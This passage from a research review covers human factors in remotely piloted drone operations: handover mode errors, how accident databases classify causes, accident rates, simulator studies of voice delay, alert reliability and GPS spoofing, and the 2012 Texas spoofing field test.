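Another pilot sometimes saw video from the wrong drone. If the signal from his own drone was weak and a maintenance worker switched on another one nearby, his screen could show the second drone's camera view. He complained that maintenance crews didn't check whether anyone was on final approach before they turned on the power. The effect is close to spoofing, although it came from routine maintenance by the pilot's own side.

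### What went wrong with controls and handovers

According to the fuller account of the drone that jumped its chocks, the receiving station was set to 80 percent power because pilots usually made this handover in flight, and their procedure called for that setting. But maintenance crews were testing the handover before take-off, and the station still had its airborne settings.

This is a clear mode error. The receiving crew were following a procedure, but it was for a different phase of flight, so telling them to follow the procedure would have been poor advice.

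Operators sometimes took control of a drone unintentionally. One pilot preparing to accept a drone had accidentally left his station's transmitters on, so he took control when he turned the antenna to pick up the drone's picture. At another site, an operator setting up a backup station skipped some checklist steps and took control of a small drone on its launcher. The engine went to full throttle and the control surfaces began to move while people were working around the drone.

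Habit caused other slips. When the drone was on the ground, one pilot regularly pressed a red emergency button to turn off the stability system, so that a moving control surface wouldn't hit the crew removing the chocks. During one flight, he meant to lower the landing gear but pressed the red button instead. The drone banked 20 degrees and dropped its nose before he recovered it. Pilots of that drone now turn the system off from the keyboard.

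Moving a function to the keyboard creates a risk that someone will trigger it by accident. On another occasion, an operator put a manual down on the keyboard. Its weight and some further handling pressed enough keys to arm the flight-termination command, and the operator cancelled it only after seeing the countdown. Pentagon testers reported nearly the same fault in the Fire Scout's control station, where a headset cord pressed the space bar, which supports this pilot's account.

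One crew had reassigned a parachute button to operate the drone's payload but left the old label on it. During a check flight, they discovered that pressing the button also cut the engine to minimum idle, which the label did not indicate. The pilot had to recover the drone from a dive.

### How researchers sort accidents

Database studies start from recorded accidents rather than pilots' memories. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed American military accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He first classified each accident as involving human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure or something else. He then divided the human-factors accidents by issue, such as alarms, display design and procedural errors. An accident could go into more than one category. He based these classifications on the causes in the records, the opinions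 of military safety staff and his own judgment.

| Drone | Period of the records | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 1989–2004 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow (Army) | 1989–2004 | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), plus 6 failures of the automatic landing system |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marine Corps) | 1986–2002 | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator (Air Force) | 1999–2003 | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |
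| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 1999–2003 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Williams rightly refused to combine these figures because the drones had such different controls. The combined figures would show human factors in 31 percent of accidents, but more than three-quarters of the sample would come from the Pioneer.

Many of the Hunter and Pioneer accidents attributed to human factors had little to do with screens or datalinks. A pilot standing outside landed these drones by eye with a hand-held controller, and left and right were reversed whenever the drone flew toward him. Landing errors accounted for 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents, and take-off errors for another seven. The remaining 15 involved crew coordination or weather and made up only 6 percent of all Pioneer accidents.

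The Predator's high figure could partly reflect its design. Williams describes critical commands without protection, an autopilot that took four menus and about seven seconds to switch off, and alarms that didn't attract attention. But the Air Force was also the only service that investigated its drone accidents in detail, and Williams had records of only its most serious mishaps. Many of his other records were a sentence long, so a report of an engine failure could easily leave out that the crew had misread a display.

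The share of accidents attributed to the interface also depends on the threshold for calling something a cause. Williams cites a study by Tvaryanas (2004), who found that reports on Predator accidents discussed interface problems in 89 percent of cases but named them as a cause in 44 percent.

Later researchers mostly use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), according to *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review of what drone pilots need to know and do. A coder using HFACS starts with an unsafe act, such as a slip or a bad decision, and works upward through the conditions behind it to supervision and the organization. When Manning and colleagues applied it to 56 Army drone accidents from 1995 to 2003, they found human error in 18 of them (32 percent), most commonly decision errors. Williams objected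 that this analysis didn't show which design flaws lay behind the errors, so he examined the Army's records himself.

The best-known military study, by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), also used HFACS. DroneLife (2026), a trade publication, still reports that human factors contributed to 60.2 percent of accidents, a figure that appears to come from the study's sample of 221 mishaps. That is nearly twice the share in the Army study. Differences between the two samples in aircraft and record quality may explain the gap as much as the coding does. The accidents are at least 20 years old, and the 2026 review warns that military findings may not apply to small civil drones with a single pilot.

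A narrow category can make a problem look rare. The same review cites Joslin, who examined 274 events in an FAA database and attributed 13 of them (4.7 percent) to situational awareness, meaning the pilot's grasp of what the aircraft was doing and what was around it. Several of the NASA incidents would fit that category, but also mode errors, control transfers or displays. A coder needs evidence of what the pilot believed to choose situational awareness, and a short report may not contain it.

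### The first event as the cause

In *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, El Safany and Bromfield (2025) read British accident investigators' drone reports from April 2015 to July 2021 and studied 60 in which the operator lost control in flight. They treated the first event in each accident as its cause and everything after it as a contributory factor.

Manufacturing failures were the most common cause, at 34 percent of cases. Automation failures caused 14 percent and communication failures 8 percent. Operator error caused only 6 percent, but made up 14 percent of the contributory factors.

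The rule is clear and easy to repeat, but it favors technical causes. An operator often errs in response to a fault, and because the fault comes first, the error can't be the cause under the rule. "Manufacturing failure" also involves human error, since somebody designed or assembled the part.

British figures from other records are quite different. According to ARPAS-UK, a drone trade association, human error caused more than 30 percent of the loss-of-control events reported in 2021 and was the most frequently reported factor. Those figures draw on operators' mandatory reports as well as investigators' findings, so the sources differ as well as the coding. Still, a reader who saw only one of these numbers would think the question more settled than it is.

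El Safany and Bromfield also found that operators didn't try to recover the drone in 55 percent of cases. They see this partly as a sign of heavy reliance on automation, but they also suggest that some operators had no time, lost sight of the drone, or didn't recognize the loss of control because no warning appeared. A drone that has lost all power can't respond to a recovery command. Operators recovered the aircraft in only three of the 60 cases, counting those with no attempt. The low number reflects the kinds of failure involved as much as the operators' performance.

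The two researchers considered HFACS for their own framework but rejected it because it leaves out automation, manufacturing and communication failures as causes. They preferred the Accident Route Matrix, a grid that military investigators had developed. Its rows are levels of influence, from the organization down to the individual, and also cover equipment and the environment. Its columns run from conditions before the day of the accident to the attempt at recovery. For drones, they replaced the entries on the crew's escape and survival with ones suited to an uncrewed aircraft.

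The matrix puts technical and human events on one timeline, so the coder can record both without having to choose between them. It doesn't show how often each factor occurs, as El Safany and Bromfield acknowledge, so anyone calculating percentages still has to decide what to count.

### A broken console and a wrong switch

In July 2004, during a test of an Altair, a relative of the Predator B, the left console malfunctioned and the crew moved control to the right one. The drone went into its lost-link mode during the transfer. The crew regained the link, but the engine stopped as the right console came online. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, reports that observers blamed a fuel switch in the wrong position. The pilot followed a checklist, restarted the engine and returned to the original altitude.

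Under El Safany and Bromfield's rule, the console fault is the cause because it happened first, and the switch is a contributory factor, so the event counts as technical. A coder using HFACS would begin with the switch, the crew's unsafe act, and count the event as human. The categories in Williams's 2004 report allow both labels, but he defined an aircraft failure as a failure of the airframe. A ground console is not part of the airframe, so a strict reading would leave only the human label.

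How an accident is coded also depends on how much the record contains. In an earlier account, from 2004, Williams described what is almost certainly the same event, relying on the same informant. He mentioned the transfer and the misplaced switch but not the broken console. Someone coding from that account would have had no reason to consider a technical cause.

The Predator B crash near Nogales followed nearly the same sequence, but without the successful restart. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues traced it directly to the display failure and the failed transfer. They then used HFACS to look for less visible errors, and argued that the official investigation had missed many of them.

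Software faults can be just as hard to classify. After a Global Hawk landed at an alternate airport, it began to taxi under a mission plan that set its taxi speed at 155 knots. It ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed. The planning software assigned this speed, which was meant for descents, whenever two consecutive waypoints differed enough in height. Its developers hadn't expected that to happen between two points on the ground. In 2004 Williams classified the accident under human factors and attributed it to a software bug, but two years later he used it as an example of automation that performed as designed.

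None of these labels is unreasonable, but an engineer deciding what to change would learn more from the order of events. Under any of them, the Altair needed a working left console and, like the Predator B, a way to block a transfer between mismatched consoles.

### Accident rates

Accident rates are calculated from counts of accidents and flying hours, and for drones one or both counts are often doubtful. The figures below come from Hobbs's chapter, except for the general aviation figure, which comes from Hobbs's webinar *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, and the small-drone figure, which appears in both the webinar and the 2016 conference talk.

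| Fleet | Date | What counts | Rate per 100,000 flight hours | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army drones | Published 2013 | Accidents | 49.3 | 4.4 for the Army's manned aircraft |
| Customs and Border Protection MQ-9s | 2006–2010 | Accidents | 53 | About 7 for general aviation |
| US Air Force MQ-9s | 2015 | Aircraft destroyed | 4.0 | 0.41 for the Air Force's manned aircraft |
| Small civil drones | Quoted in 2016 | Aircraft lost | About 300 | None given |

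The Customs and Border Protection fleet flew relatively few hours, so a single crash could change its rate considerably. If it had flown 10,000 hours, for example, one more accident would have raised the rate by 10 per 100,000 hours. The Army has acknowledged underreporting, so its figure may be too low.

Hobbs considers the Air Force comparison more reliable. A service is less likely to overlook a destroyed aircraft than a damaged one, and "destroyed" means much the same thing for manned and unmanned aircraft. In 2015, the MQ-9 was about ten times as likely to be destroyed per flight hour as a manned aircraft, although its record had improved. Hobbs also blames uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the difference came from the interface.

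The 2015 figure is now 11 years old, and more recent numbers don't necessarily update it. DroneLife reports that NASA's voluntary reporting system had processed nearly 700 drone reports as of 2025, at about 18 a month. This is a useful collection of errors, far larger than the one Hobbs and his colleagues had in 2016, but it doesn't include total flying hours. More reports could therefore mean more errors, more drones in the air or more pilots willing to report.

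Missing data on hours flown also weaken conclusions about experience. In El Safany and Bromfield's sample, 62 percent of accidents involved operators with less than 20 hours on the type of drone they were flying. If most operators have less than 20 hours on their aircraft, or if beginners do most of the flying, the percentage could be that high even if experience made no difference. El Safany and Bromfield recommend a minimum number of flying hours, which may still be sensible.

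Accidents involving small private drones are probably the largest gap in the records. Private flights made up only 3 percent of the accidents in that sample, even though private owners operate more drones than the other groups. El Safany and Bromfield suspect that many private accidents go unreported. If a hobbyist's drone loses its link and crashes into a lake, the owner may be the only person who knows.

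## Simulator experiments with delayed, failing or false information

Researchers who use a simulator can record every flight, including the uneventful ones that accident files leave out.

### Delayed controls and delayed voices

In the simulated drone landings, each Brazilian Air Force pilot flew three times with the delay, and the head-up display changed between flights. The results therefore don't show how delay changes performance, unlike those from the experiment with drivers of a ground robot.

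Voice delay is easier to isolate because a researcher can delay the radio without changing the controls. Researchers usually count "step-ons", in which two people transmit at once and block each other.

Suppose the voice delay is two seconds each way. The remote pilot hears the frequency fall quiet two seconds late. She starts talking immediately, but her voice takes another two seconds to reach the frequency. If anyone else starts talking during those four seconds, their transmissions will overlap, even though she listened first. If other people start calls at random, once every ten seconds on average, the chance of an overlap is about 33 percent. With a delay of 400 milliseconds each way, it is about 8 percent. On a quieter frequency, with a call every 30 seconds on average, the chances fall to about 12 and 3 percent.

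Real calls aren't random, because a controller who asks a question normally waits for the answer. Even so, the arithmetic shows why researchers expect delay to do more harm in heavy traffic.

In the 2013 conference paper *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller's Acceptability Ratings*, Vu, Morales and colleagues had eight experienced air traffic controllers manage simulated traffic into Los Angeles that included one drone. The researchers delayed the drone pilot's voice by 1.5 or 5 seconds and, separately, the start of each maneuver by 1.5 or 5 seconds. After every 40-minute scenario, the controllers rated the delays from 1 to 7. They rated the shorter voice delay acceptable (4 or more) 92 percent of the time and the longer one 64 percent of the time.

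These percentages are uncertain because they rest on only 14 ratings for each delay. The researchers excluded one controller for not following instructions, which left seven, and they could separate the two voice delays only in scenarios where the delay stayed constant, of which there were two for each delay. The fall from 92 to 64 percent therefore amounts to about four ratings. The average ratings didn't differ significantly, and even with the longer delay they never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

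The delay before each maneuver mattered less. With the longer setting, the drone started each maneuver about ten seconds after the controller's instruction, but the controllers said they hardly paid attention to the delay. The drone flew at only 110 knots, so a late turn didn't disturb other traffic. The controllers would have minded more with a faster aircraft.

When the drone's voice delay was long, the controllers were also less satisfied with airplanes that had no added delay. They rated replies from those airplanes' pilots unacceptable 29 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the drone's delay was short, although the pilots still answered within about a second. Vu and colleagues suspect that step-ons by the drone's pilot slowed everyone's replies slightly.

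A second possible reason comes from a 1960s Bell Laboratories study, described in *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay on En Route Air Traffic* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022). Researchers secretly added delays to office telephone lines. The callers mostly didn't notice the delay, and when a call felt wrong, they tended to blame the other person for being inattentive, slow or rude.

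Accounts conflict on whether the longer delay caused more step-ons. According to Hobbs, a 2015 report by Vu and colleagues found comparable rates at 1.5 and 5 seconds. In the 2013 paper, Vu and colleagues write that the drone's pilot stepped on other people's transmissions more often when the delay was long, but they give no counts. Neither account includes a drone with no added delay, so even equal rates wouldn't show that delay is harmless, since most of the harm could already occur at 1.5 seconds.

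The later experiment by Hayashi and colleagues supports an increase in step-ons with longer delays. They paired eight retired controllers with eight remote pilots, six of whom flew military drones, for 48 runs of about 45 minutes each in simulated airspace north of San Francisco. The voice delay was 400, 900 or 2,000 milliseconds in each direction, and traffic was light or heavy. Runs at 2,000 milliseconds averaged 1.75 more step-ons involving the remote pilot than runs at 400 milliseconds, a large increase given that the average over all runs was about 1.9.

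Vu and colleagues delayed what the drone's pilot said but not what he heard, so their figures are already round-trip delays. When the delays in both experiments are expressed as round-trip delays, the results agree better than the experiments' descriptions suggest.

| Round-trip voice delay | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Hayashi and colleagues | Baseline for their comparison |
| 1.5 s | Vu and colleagues | 92 percent of ratings acceptable |
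| 1.8 s | Hayashi and colleagues | No major harm found |
| 4.0 s | Hayashi and colleagues | 1.75 more step-ons per run than at 0.8 s |
| 5.0 s | Vu and colleagues | 64 percent of ratings acceptable; more step-ons |

In both, problems begin at a delay somewhere between about two and four seconds. That is well above the US limit for voice delay, but an experiment with eight controllers could easily miss a smaller effect at shorter delays.

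Hayashi and colleagues also tested whether delayed voice communication made the drone turn late. In every run, the drone came into conflict with one airplane that the controller's radar couldn't show. The remote pilot received an alert and, if possible, had to ask the controller's permission before turning. The alert became a warning if the drone came within 30 seconds of losing safe separation.

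This happened in seven runs: five with the longest delay, two with the shortest and none with the middle one. Hayashi and colleagues report a significant difference between the longest and shortest delays (p = 0.042), using a regression that allowed for differences between participants. A plain comparison of the counts is much less convincing, because with 16 runs at each delay, a gap as large as 5 against 2 would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time.

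The pilots' accounts make the link more believable than the count does. They said they sometimes had to wait for a gap on the radio or repeat a blocked message. In one busy run, step-ons blocked both of a pilot's calls, so he turned without permission and told the controller afterward. He wasn't worried, and most of the other remote pilots seemed to agree that they could turn first and explain later. A controller from another session said an aircraft turning without asking could be a serious problem because it might enter a busy stream of traffic.

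Six of the eight controllers said they changed how they communicated with manned flights in busy runs with the longest delay. Across the experiment, some controllers said they ignored the drone when traffic was heavy, while others said they gave it priority and made the other flights wait. Either choice could surprise a remote pilot who doesn't know that his own link is the reason.

Hayashi and colleagues think their experiment understated the effects of delay in practice. Their stand-in pilots waited patiently for the drone's turn, and people could still partly hear a blocked message. The drone's controls also worked without delay, whereas a slow satellite link would delay both commands and speech.

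### Alerts that miss faults and alerts that cry wolf

Software in a control station can alert the operator when an engine reading goes outside set limits. When the readings of healthy and failing engines overlap, tightening the limits catches more faults but also raises more false alerts about healthy engines, and loosening them does the reverse.

In *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens ran two experiments on how the two errors affect drone operators. Participants navigated a simulated drone through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. Dixon and Wickens distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent.

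False alerts reduce compliance, because an operator who has checked several and found nothing wrong will respond more slowly to the next alert or ignore it. When the system misses a real fault, reliance falls, since the operator can no longer assume that all is well when there is no alert and has to keep checking the readings herself.

A second experiment from the same research group measured where people looked. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, divided participants into four groups:

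- no automatic monitor
- a monitor that was always right
- a monitor that was 60 percent reliable and tended to raise false alerts
- a monitor that was 60 percent reliable and tended to miss faults.

The participants also had to complete a demanding mission and search the ground. The results were consistent with the split between compliance and reliance. More misses made people attend more to the raw readings, and they did worse on the other task.

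A rough calculation shows why an alert that misses faults takes up so much of an operator's time. Suppose she must catch a fault within 30 seconds and can't rely on the alert to report it. She has to check the readings every 30 seconds, and at two seconds per check, she spends four minutes of every hour on this even if nothing fails. If the alert catches every fault but sounds falsely four times an hour, and each false alarm takes five seconds to check, she loses only 20 seconds an hour.

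The false alerts can still do more damage when something does fail. If the operator takes 20 seconds to finish what she is doing before she checks, she loses those 20 seconds at the start of a real emergency. The harm from false alerts is concentrated in the few moments when an alert is right, whereas the harm from misses is spread over the whole flight.

Dixon and Wickens's own data only partly supported the idea that false alerts affect compliance alone and misses affect reliance alone. One would expect some overlap, because frequent false alerts make a system look broken, and an operator who thinks it is broken has little reason to assume that no alert means no problem.

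The experiments probably understate how easily operators learn to ignore alerts, because faults are rare in service but must be frequent in a simulator for researchers to measure the response. Suppose an engine fault occurs once in 500 flight hours, and the monitor always catches it but also raises a false alert once in 20 hours. The monitor will then raise 25 false alerts for every real one, so an operator who responds slowly to each alert will usually be right to do so.

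The pilot who set his lost-link time-out to nearly the length of the mission had similarly stopped complying after too many needless turns for home. A display that freezes without a warning, by contrast, is a miss, meaning a fault that the system fails to report.

### False navigation data

A drone that accepts a spoofed position without warning effectively has a navigation alert that always misses spoofing. The operator therefore has to keep checking the position against other information, even during hundreds of flights when nothing is wrong.

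Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested whether people notice false navigation data. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172, a light airplane with the pilot on board. Seven had no license, 14 had a private license, and nine had a commercial license or an instructor rating. Each made three short flights, and no alarm sounded on any of them.

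| Flight | False information | Where it could lead the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers, about 15 minutes | Distance, time and heading | To another airport, farther south |
| Approach to Tampa in poor weather, about 10 minutes | Heading and speed | To the wrong one of two parallel runways |
| Take-off from Daytona Beach, about 5 minutes | Speed falling to zero | Into unnecessary engine-failure procedures |

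On average, the students took 46.7 seconds to respond. They spent 70.7 percent of their observed gaze time on the main flight instruments and related navigation readings, and very little on the map during the second and third flights. They all seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed.

Students with more experience were misled less often or got into less danger, and Durieux and colleagues report a significant association (p = 0.005). They also report that experience sped up the response, from an average of 52.3 seconds in the least experienced group to 46.9 and then 42.0 seconds in the more experienced groups. The statistical test behind the claim about response time appears to be wrong.

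The test gives an F value of 221.90, which measures how far apart the groups are compared with the variation inside them, and a critical value of 7.71. The critical value should be about 3.35 for three groups with 30 people in all, while 7.71 is the value for two groups of three numbers each. Comparing the labels 1, 2 and 3 for the levels of experience with the three average times gives exactly 221.90. The test therefore seems to have shown only that the response times were larger numbers than the labels. Readers can't tell whether a gap of ten seconds was due to chance without knowing how much the times varied within each group.

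The second and third flights have another problem. An airplane like the Cessna measures its airspeed from air pressure, so GPS spoofing wouldn't normally make the airspeed indicator drop to zero. It was sensible for a student to conclude that the indicator had failed, but Durieux and colleagues counted this belief, and the procedures that followed from it, as a failure to deal with spoofing. The first flight is a better test, because distance, time and heading to the next waypoint do depend on satellite navigation.

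On that flight, the simulator couldn't falsify the moving map, so a student who compared the map with the main instruments could see that the airplane was leaving its route. A spoofed drone's map would not show the error.

The experiment is relevant to drones mainly because of how people explained the problem. A remote pilot could also mistake spoofing for a broken instrument, and the pilot at Nogales misread a fault in much the same way from a control station. Durieux and colleagues found signs of this tendency at all three levels of experience. But one analyst made those judgments without a validated scale, so they are best treated as observations that another team should check.

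The average time of 46.7 seconds applies less well to drones. A drone flying at 50 meters per second covers about 2.3 kilometers in that time. A drone operator might take longer, because he has no cockpit view and is often busy with a camera. Some of the false readings in the simulator changed abruptly, but when a reading shifts gradually, it isn't clear when the operator could first have noticed.

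Zhu, Cummings, Pajic and colleagues have studied the drone version of this task, in which the operator compares the camera view with the map to decide whether someone has hacked the aircraft. The comparison is hard mostly because of geometry. Suppose the camera points straight down and its picture covers a strip of ground 400 meters wide. If the reported position drifts by one meter per second, a road that should be in the center of the picture will be 50 meters off after 50 seconds, an eighth of the picture's width. The operator could easily attribute this to a slight camera tilt. After 200 seconds, the road will have reached the edge of the picture, and the mismatch should be obvious to anyone who looks for it.

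The operator also has to interrupt other work to look, as did the participants whose monitor missed faults. If she is using the camera to follow a vehicle, she can't also point it at a landmark. She may never encounter the threat she is checking for, so it would be unwise to rely on her to keep checking without some prompt.

### Showing the operator the state of the link

The interface also needs some way to alert the operator when a link is slow or about to fail. In 2016, Hobbs noted a lack of research on this, but that may have changed since.

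Experiments on voice delay give some reason to think that operators won't notice a poor link unaided. The Bell Laboratories callers mostly didn't recognize a delay on their own lines. In the experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, the remote pilots' workload ratings stayed generally low even when the controllers' ratings rose. Each pilot had only one aircraft to look after, but his slow replies held up a controller handling many, so he was badly placed to judge how much trouble his link was causing.

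Hobbs describes two displays that operators already use. One shows the current signal strength. It can warn of a failing link, but it doesn't show how old the information on the other screens is. The other is a coverage map, which usually shows where terrain or obstructions will block the signal. It can help an operator avoid turning into a dead zone, but only if the map is right for the drone's height.

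Research suggests that traffic displays work better when they help the operator act on the information they show. Hobbs reports simulations by Rorie, Fern and Shively (2016) in which some remote pilots had a display that only showed nearby aircraft, while others had one that also suggested a range of safe maneuvers. Pilots who received suggestions reacted sooner, made smaller maneuvers, and came too close to other aircraft less often and less severely.

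A link display could follow the same principle. It could show that the picture is three seconds old, that the present heading will put a ridge between the drone and the antenna in two minutes, and which turns would keep the link open, instead of four bars of signal strength. This is only an analogy with traffic suggestions, which help with a conflict the pilot can already see. A link warning concerns a loss that may never happen, and if the predictions are often wrong, operators will treat them like any other false alert.

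A fairly simple experiment could settle this. Operators would fly the same route with the same outages, some with a strength indicator alone, others with the age of the data added, and others with a prediction as well. Researchers could count how often each group acted on a frozen picture, repeated a command unnecessarily or turned toward high ground just before an outage. They would also have to include long periods with a good link, to see whether operators stopped looking at the display.

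Air traffic controllers may need a display too. Hobbs suggests a countdown beside the drone's symbol to show when the drone will begin its lost-link procedure. In the voice-delay experiment, seven of the eight controllers wanted a mark showing that the aircraft was remotely piloted, and most of them wanted it in the block of text beside the aircraft's symbol. The eighth thought controllers should treat all aircraft alike. These preferences don't show that a mark would reduce errors, but with one, controllers would at least know that a slow reply may have a cause other than an inattentive pilot.

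### How much the experiments can support

Small samples are a particular problem when an error is uncommon. If one operator in 20 would misread a display, the chance that nobody in an experiment misreads it is 66 percent with eight participants and 21 percent with 30. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, recruited 131 participants to operate several simulated drones. In a sample that size, the chance that nobody would make this error is about one in 800. A small experiment can detect an effect that is large enough, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exists.

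The controllers in both voice-delay experiments had decades of experience, so newly trained controllers may perform worse than the results suggest. The student pilots in the spoofing experiment are poor substitutes for military drone crews, but they are not obviously worse substitutes for the many civil operators who have little flying experience of any kind.

Participants also tend to expect trouble. The controllers in the 2021 runs knew that the drone had a voice delay, though not how long it was. The student pilots received false information on every flight, so by the third one they had reason to suspect the instruments before anything happened. An operator who has flown for a year without seeing a spoofed position would probably take longer to suspect one. Simulator detection times are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

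The lack of real consequences in a simulator is harder to correct for, because it can bias the results in either direction. Durieux and colleagues saw some students act in ways that would have been seriously hazardous in a real airplane, which would exaggerate the danger. They also think workload was lower than in flight, which would make the task look too easy.

None of the experimental flights whose length is given above lasted more than about 45 minutes, and sessions this short leave out boredom and fatigue. Thompson and colleagues (2006), cited by Hobbs, found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among US Air Force Predator pilots, and identified the control station itself as a major contributor to the boredom. A rested volunteer in an afternoon session also differs from the pilot at Nogales, who changed consoles at 3:30 in the morning. Wohleber et al. partly addressed this by studying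 how fatigue, accuracy and dependence on automation changed with time on the task.

The finding that researchers have repeated most often is that long voice delays increase step-ons. Hayashi and colleagues list four earlier simulations that found this, and the 2015 report, as Hobbs summarizes it, is the exception. Results on the role of traffic are less consistent. In one of the four simulations, Nadler and colleagues found more step-ons only when traffic exceeded the sector's normal peak, while Hayashi and colleagues found them in light traffic as well. The delay in Hayashi and colleagues' experiment was several times longer, which could explain the difference.

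Misses and false alerts had different effects in more than one experiment, but the same research group at the University of Illinois ran these experiments, using similar tasks. A replication by an independent group would therefore add more than another experiment from that laboratory.

The best-supported result on spoofing is that pilots keep looking at their main instruments. Durieux and colleagues compare their figure of 70.7 percent with nearly 60 percent in an earlier experiment by Gontar and colleagues (2018), who used professional pilots. Both experiments put the pilot in a cockpit, and a drone operator's gaze may follow a different pattern because the camera picture competes for attention. The supposed benefit of experience for reaction time hasn't been properly tested and shouldn't yet count as a finding.

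## Security tests and cyberattacks on drones

In a security test, someone attacks a working drone with its owner's permission. The test shows how a real receiver, autopilot and airframe respond to false information, which a simulator can only approximate. In the best-known example, on June 19, 2012, a University of Texas team sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone and made it dive toward the New Mexico desert.

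### The Texas field test

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test that a university team carried out at White Sands Missile Range at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's Hornet Mini, an $80,000 drone about five feet (1.5 meters) long, of a type that police forces used. The ground controller ordered the drone to hover about 60 feet (18 meters) up, where it held its position automatically. The team then transmitted imitation GPS signals from a hilltop 620 meters away, and the drone's receiver accepted them immediately.

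The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot, which was trying to hold a fixed height, made the drone descend. Todd Humphreys, who led the research, told the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2012 that a safety pilot took manual control when the drone was about 10 feet (3 meters) from the ground.

Humphreys called the drone's false estimate of its own position a "ghost" aircraft. A control station displays the drone's estimate, so an operator would have seen the ghost holding roughly the right height while the real aircraft fell. *Aviation Week*, in a passage reposted by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, described the operator in the test video as "unaware control has been hijacked".

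The safety pilot was at the site and could watch the drone directly. An operator relying on a screen would have had little time to react, because a drone sinking at two meters per second falls 60 feet in about nine seconds. The student pilots in the simulator took far longer than that on average to respond to false readings.

Two safeguards on the Hornet Mini failed to protect it from the false GPS signals. Its receiver discarded any satellite signals that disagreed with the others, but the false signals all agreed. The drone also had an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. However, it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, and the false speed was enough to cause the dive.

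Accounts of the test differ on whether the drone crashed, though in both versions the automation failed to save it. The abstract of *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) refers to navigation errors that caused the drone to crash. In Humphreys's testimony and the later article *Hacking Drones* (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013), the safety pilot prevented a crash. The abstract may mean that the drone would have crashed without help.

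The drone's configuration is also in dispute, which affects how widely the result applies. Shepard and his colleagues wrote that the drone was in its "stock" condition, but Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that the team had switched off a mode for flying without GPS. The manufacturer said this mode came with all its products, though it had an interest in saying so. Even if the mode had been available, it would have helped only if something had detected that the GPS signal was false, and the receiver's own check had not.

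The test covered a hovering drone that used unencrypted civil signals. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), the team planned to try a moving drone from 10 kilometers away the following year. The team controlled the drone only briefly in 2012. To steer a drone precisely, an attacker has to know its true position at every moment and anticipate how its autopilot will respond. Shepard and colleagues concluded that causing a crash was easy but fine control was difficult, so the test is stronger evidence that an attacker can bring a drone down than that he can fly it somewhere intact.

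### False commands, telemetry, video and control stations

False navigation signals cause the drone to miscalculate its position, and it then sends the wrong position to its operator. An attacker can also falsify the messages between the drone and the operator or tamper with the control station.

| What is false | What the drone does | What the operator sees | Likely wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
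| Commands | Follows the attacker's orders | True readings of a maneuver the operator didn't order | Treating the attack as an equipment fault |
| Telemetry | Flies correctly until the operator intervenes | A false position, height or condition | Correcting an error that doesn't exist |
| Video | Flies correctly until the operator intervenes | A picture from another place or time | Landing or choosing a target from the wrong picture |
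| Control station | Follows whatever the station sends | Anything the intruder chooses to display | Trusting orders and readings that the station has changed |

When an attacker sends false commands, the operator can at least see that something is wrong. If the drone descends unexpectedly, the operator can order it to climb, and it does until another false command sends it down again. This looks much like an autopilot fault. The operator might cut the link to start the lost-link procedure, as the crew did at Nogales. But if the drone still accepts the attacker's messages, cutting the link removes the only genuine commands it was receiving.

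False telemetry can lead an operator to crash a drone that is working properly. Suppose a drone is holding its assigned altitude of 1,500 meters as it approaches a 1,300-meter ridge, but altered telemetry shows it at 1,800 meters. The operator orders it to 1,500 meters. The drone is already there, so it does not descend, and the display still shows 1,800. She concludes that the autopilot has stopped responding and takes manual control. She descends until the screen shows 1,500 meters, which puts the drone at 1,200 meters, below the top of the ridge.

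The autopilot in this example had the right height, so leaving it alone would have kept the drone safe. If the false information had come from spoofed navigation, the autopilot would have been wrong too. The operator can't tell from the height on the screen which case it is, though the two call for opposite responses.

False video is dangerous partly because operators use the camera to check the map. Replayed video of an empty road could convince an operator that it was safe to land there or, with an armed drone, to fire. Operators can also trust genuine video over a correct warning, as the Watchkeeper crew did when they cut their engine. An operator could test for a replay by moving the camera and seeing whether the picture moves with it, but she would first need a reason to suspect one.

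Intercepting video is a different kind of attack. *Securing a UAV Using Individual Characteristics From an EEG Signal* (Singandhupe, La and colleagues, 2017) refers to a "hijacking" of Predator video in 2009, but it describes militants in Iraq watching an unprotected feed. The militants gained useful information without changing the picture on the crew's screen.

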